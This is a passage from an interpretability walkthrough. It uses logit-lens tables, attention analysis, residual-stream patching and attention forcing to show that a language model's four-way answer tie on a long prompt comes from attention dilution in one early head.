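The analyst next applies the logit lens to both versions. C's lead is its logit minus the average logit of the other three letters.

| Layer | Mass, long version | C's lead, long version | Mass, short version | C's lead, short version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 24 | 0.70 | −0.1 | 0.75 | 2.6 |
| 28 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.97 | 4.1 |
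| 32 | 0.97 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 4.6 |

In the long version, C never leads. Direct logit attribution shows no component adding or subtracting more than 0.2, so large contributions are not cancelling each other out. The final σ is only 5% higher than in the short version, which is far too small an increase to remove a lead of 4.6. Late flattening is therefore unlikely.

Two heads in the attention maps could be the cause. A head in layer 22 gives the C label a weight of 0.85 in the short version, but in the long version it gives the four labels 0.23, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.21. An earlier head, in layer 14, gives the word "Thursdays" 0.60 in the short version and 0.015 in the long one. The analyst first guesses that the late layers make all four letters more likely but can't match the day to its label in such a long prompt. The matching seems to fail in the layer-22 head.

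To test the guess, the analyst copies the residual stream at the last position after layer 18 from a short run into the long one. The short run lists Thursday under A instead of C, its label in the long run, so the patched model would answer A if the copied stream already contained the chosen letter. If the stream contains only the day, the model should answer C if the late layers can match days to labels, and the tie should remain if they can't. The patched model gives C a share of 0.94, which rules out the first guess, because the late layers can choose the answer when the day reaches them.

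That leaves the layer-14 head. The ratio of its weight on "Thursdays" to its weight on all other tokens fell about a hundredfold, from 1.5 to 0.015. The number of competing tokens grew by about the same factor, as dilution would predict. The analyst resets the weight on "Thursdays" to 0.60 in the long version, reduces the head's other weights in proportion, and lets the later layers run normally.

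| Run of the long version | Logits of A, B, C, D | Candidate mass | Normalised entropy | C's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.12, 14.04, 14.00, 14.00 | 0.970 | 0.999 | −0.05 |
| Stream patched after layer 18 | 13.90, 13.80, 17.70, 13.80 | 0.997 | 0.21 | 3.9 |
| Attention forced onto "Thursdays" | 14.00, 13.90, 17.10, 13.90 | 0.995 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| Attention forced onto a random word | 14.10, 14.00, 14.20, 14.00 | 0.971 | 0.997 | 0.2 |

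Forcing the attention gives C a share of 0.89, mostly by raising C's own logit. The layer-22 head now gives the C label 0.78 of its weight, so its even attention resulted from the missing day. Forcing the same weight onto 50 random words, one at a time, never changes C's lead by more than 0.3. When the word in the guide is "Sundays" and the analyst forces attention onto it, D leads instead.

Forcing the pattern recovers about 70% of the difference between the long and short versions. Attention may also be diluted in other heads that retrieve the day, and forcing several of them together would test this. Ablating the layer-14 head in the long version changes C's lead by only 0.1, so an analyst who relied on that ablation alone would dismiss the head responsible for most of the tie.
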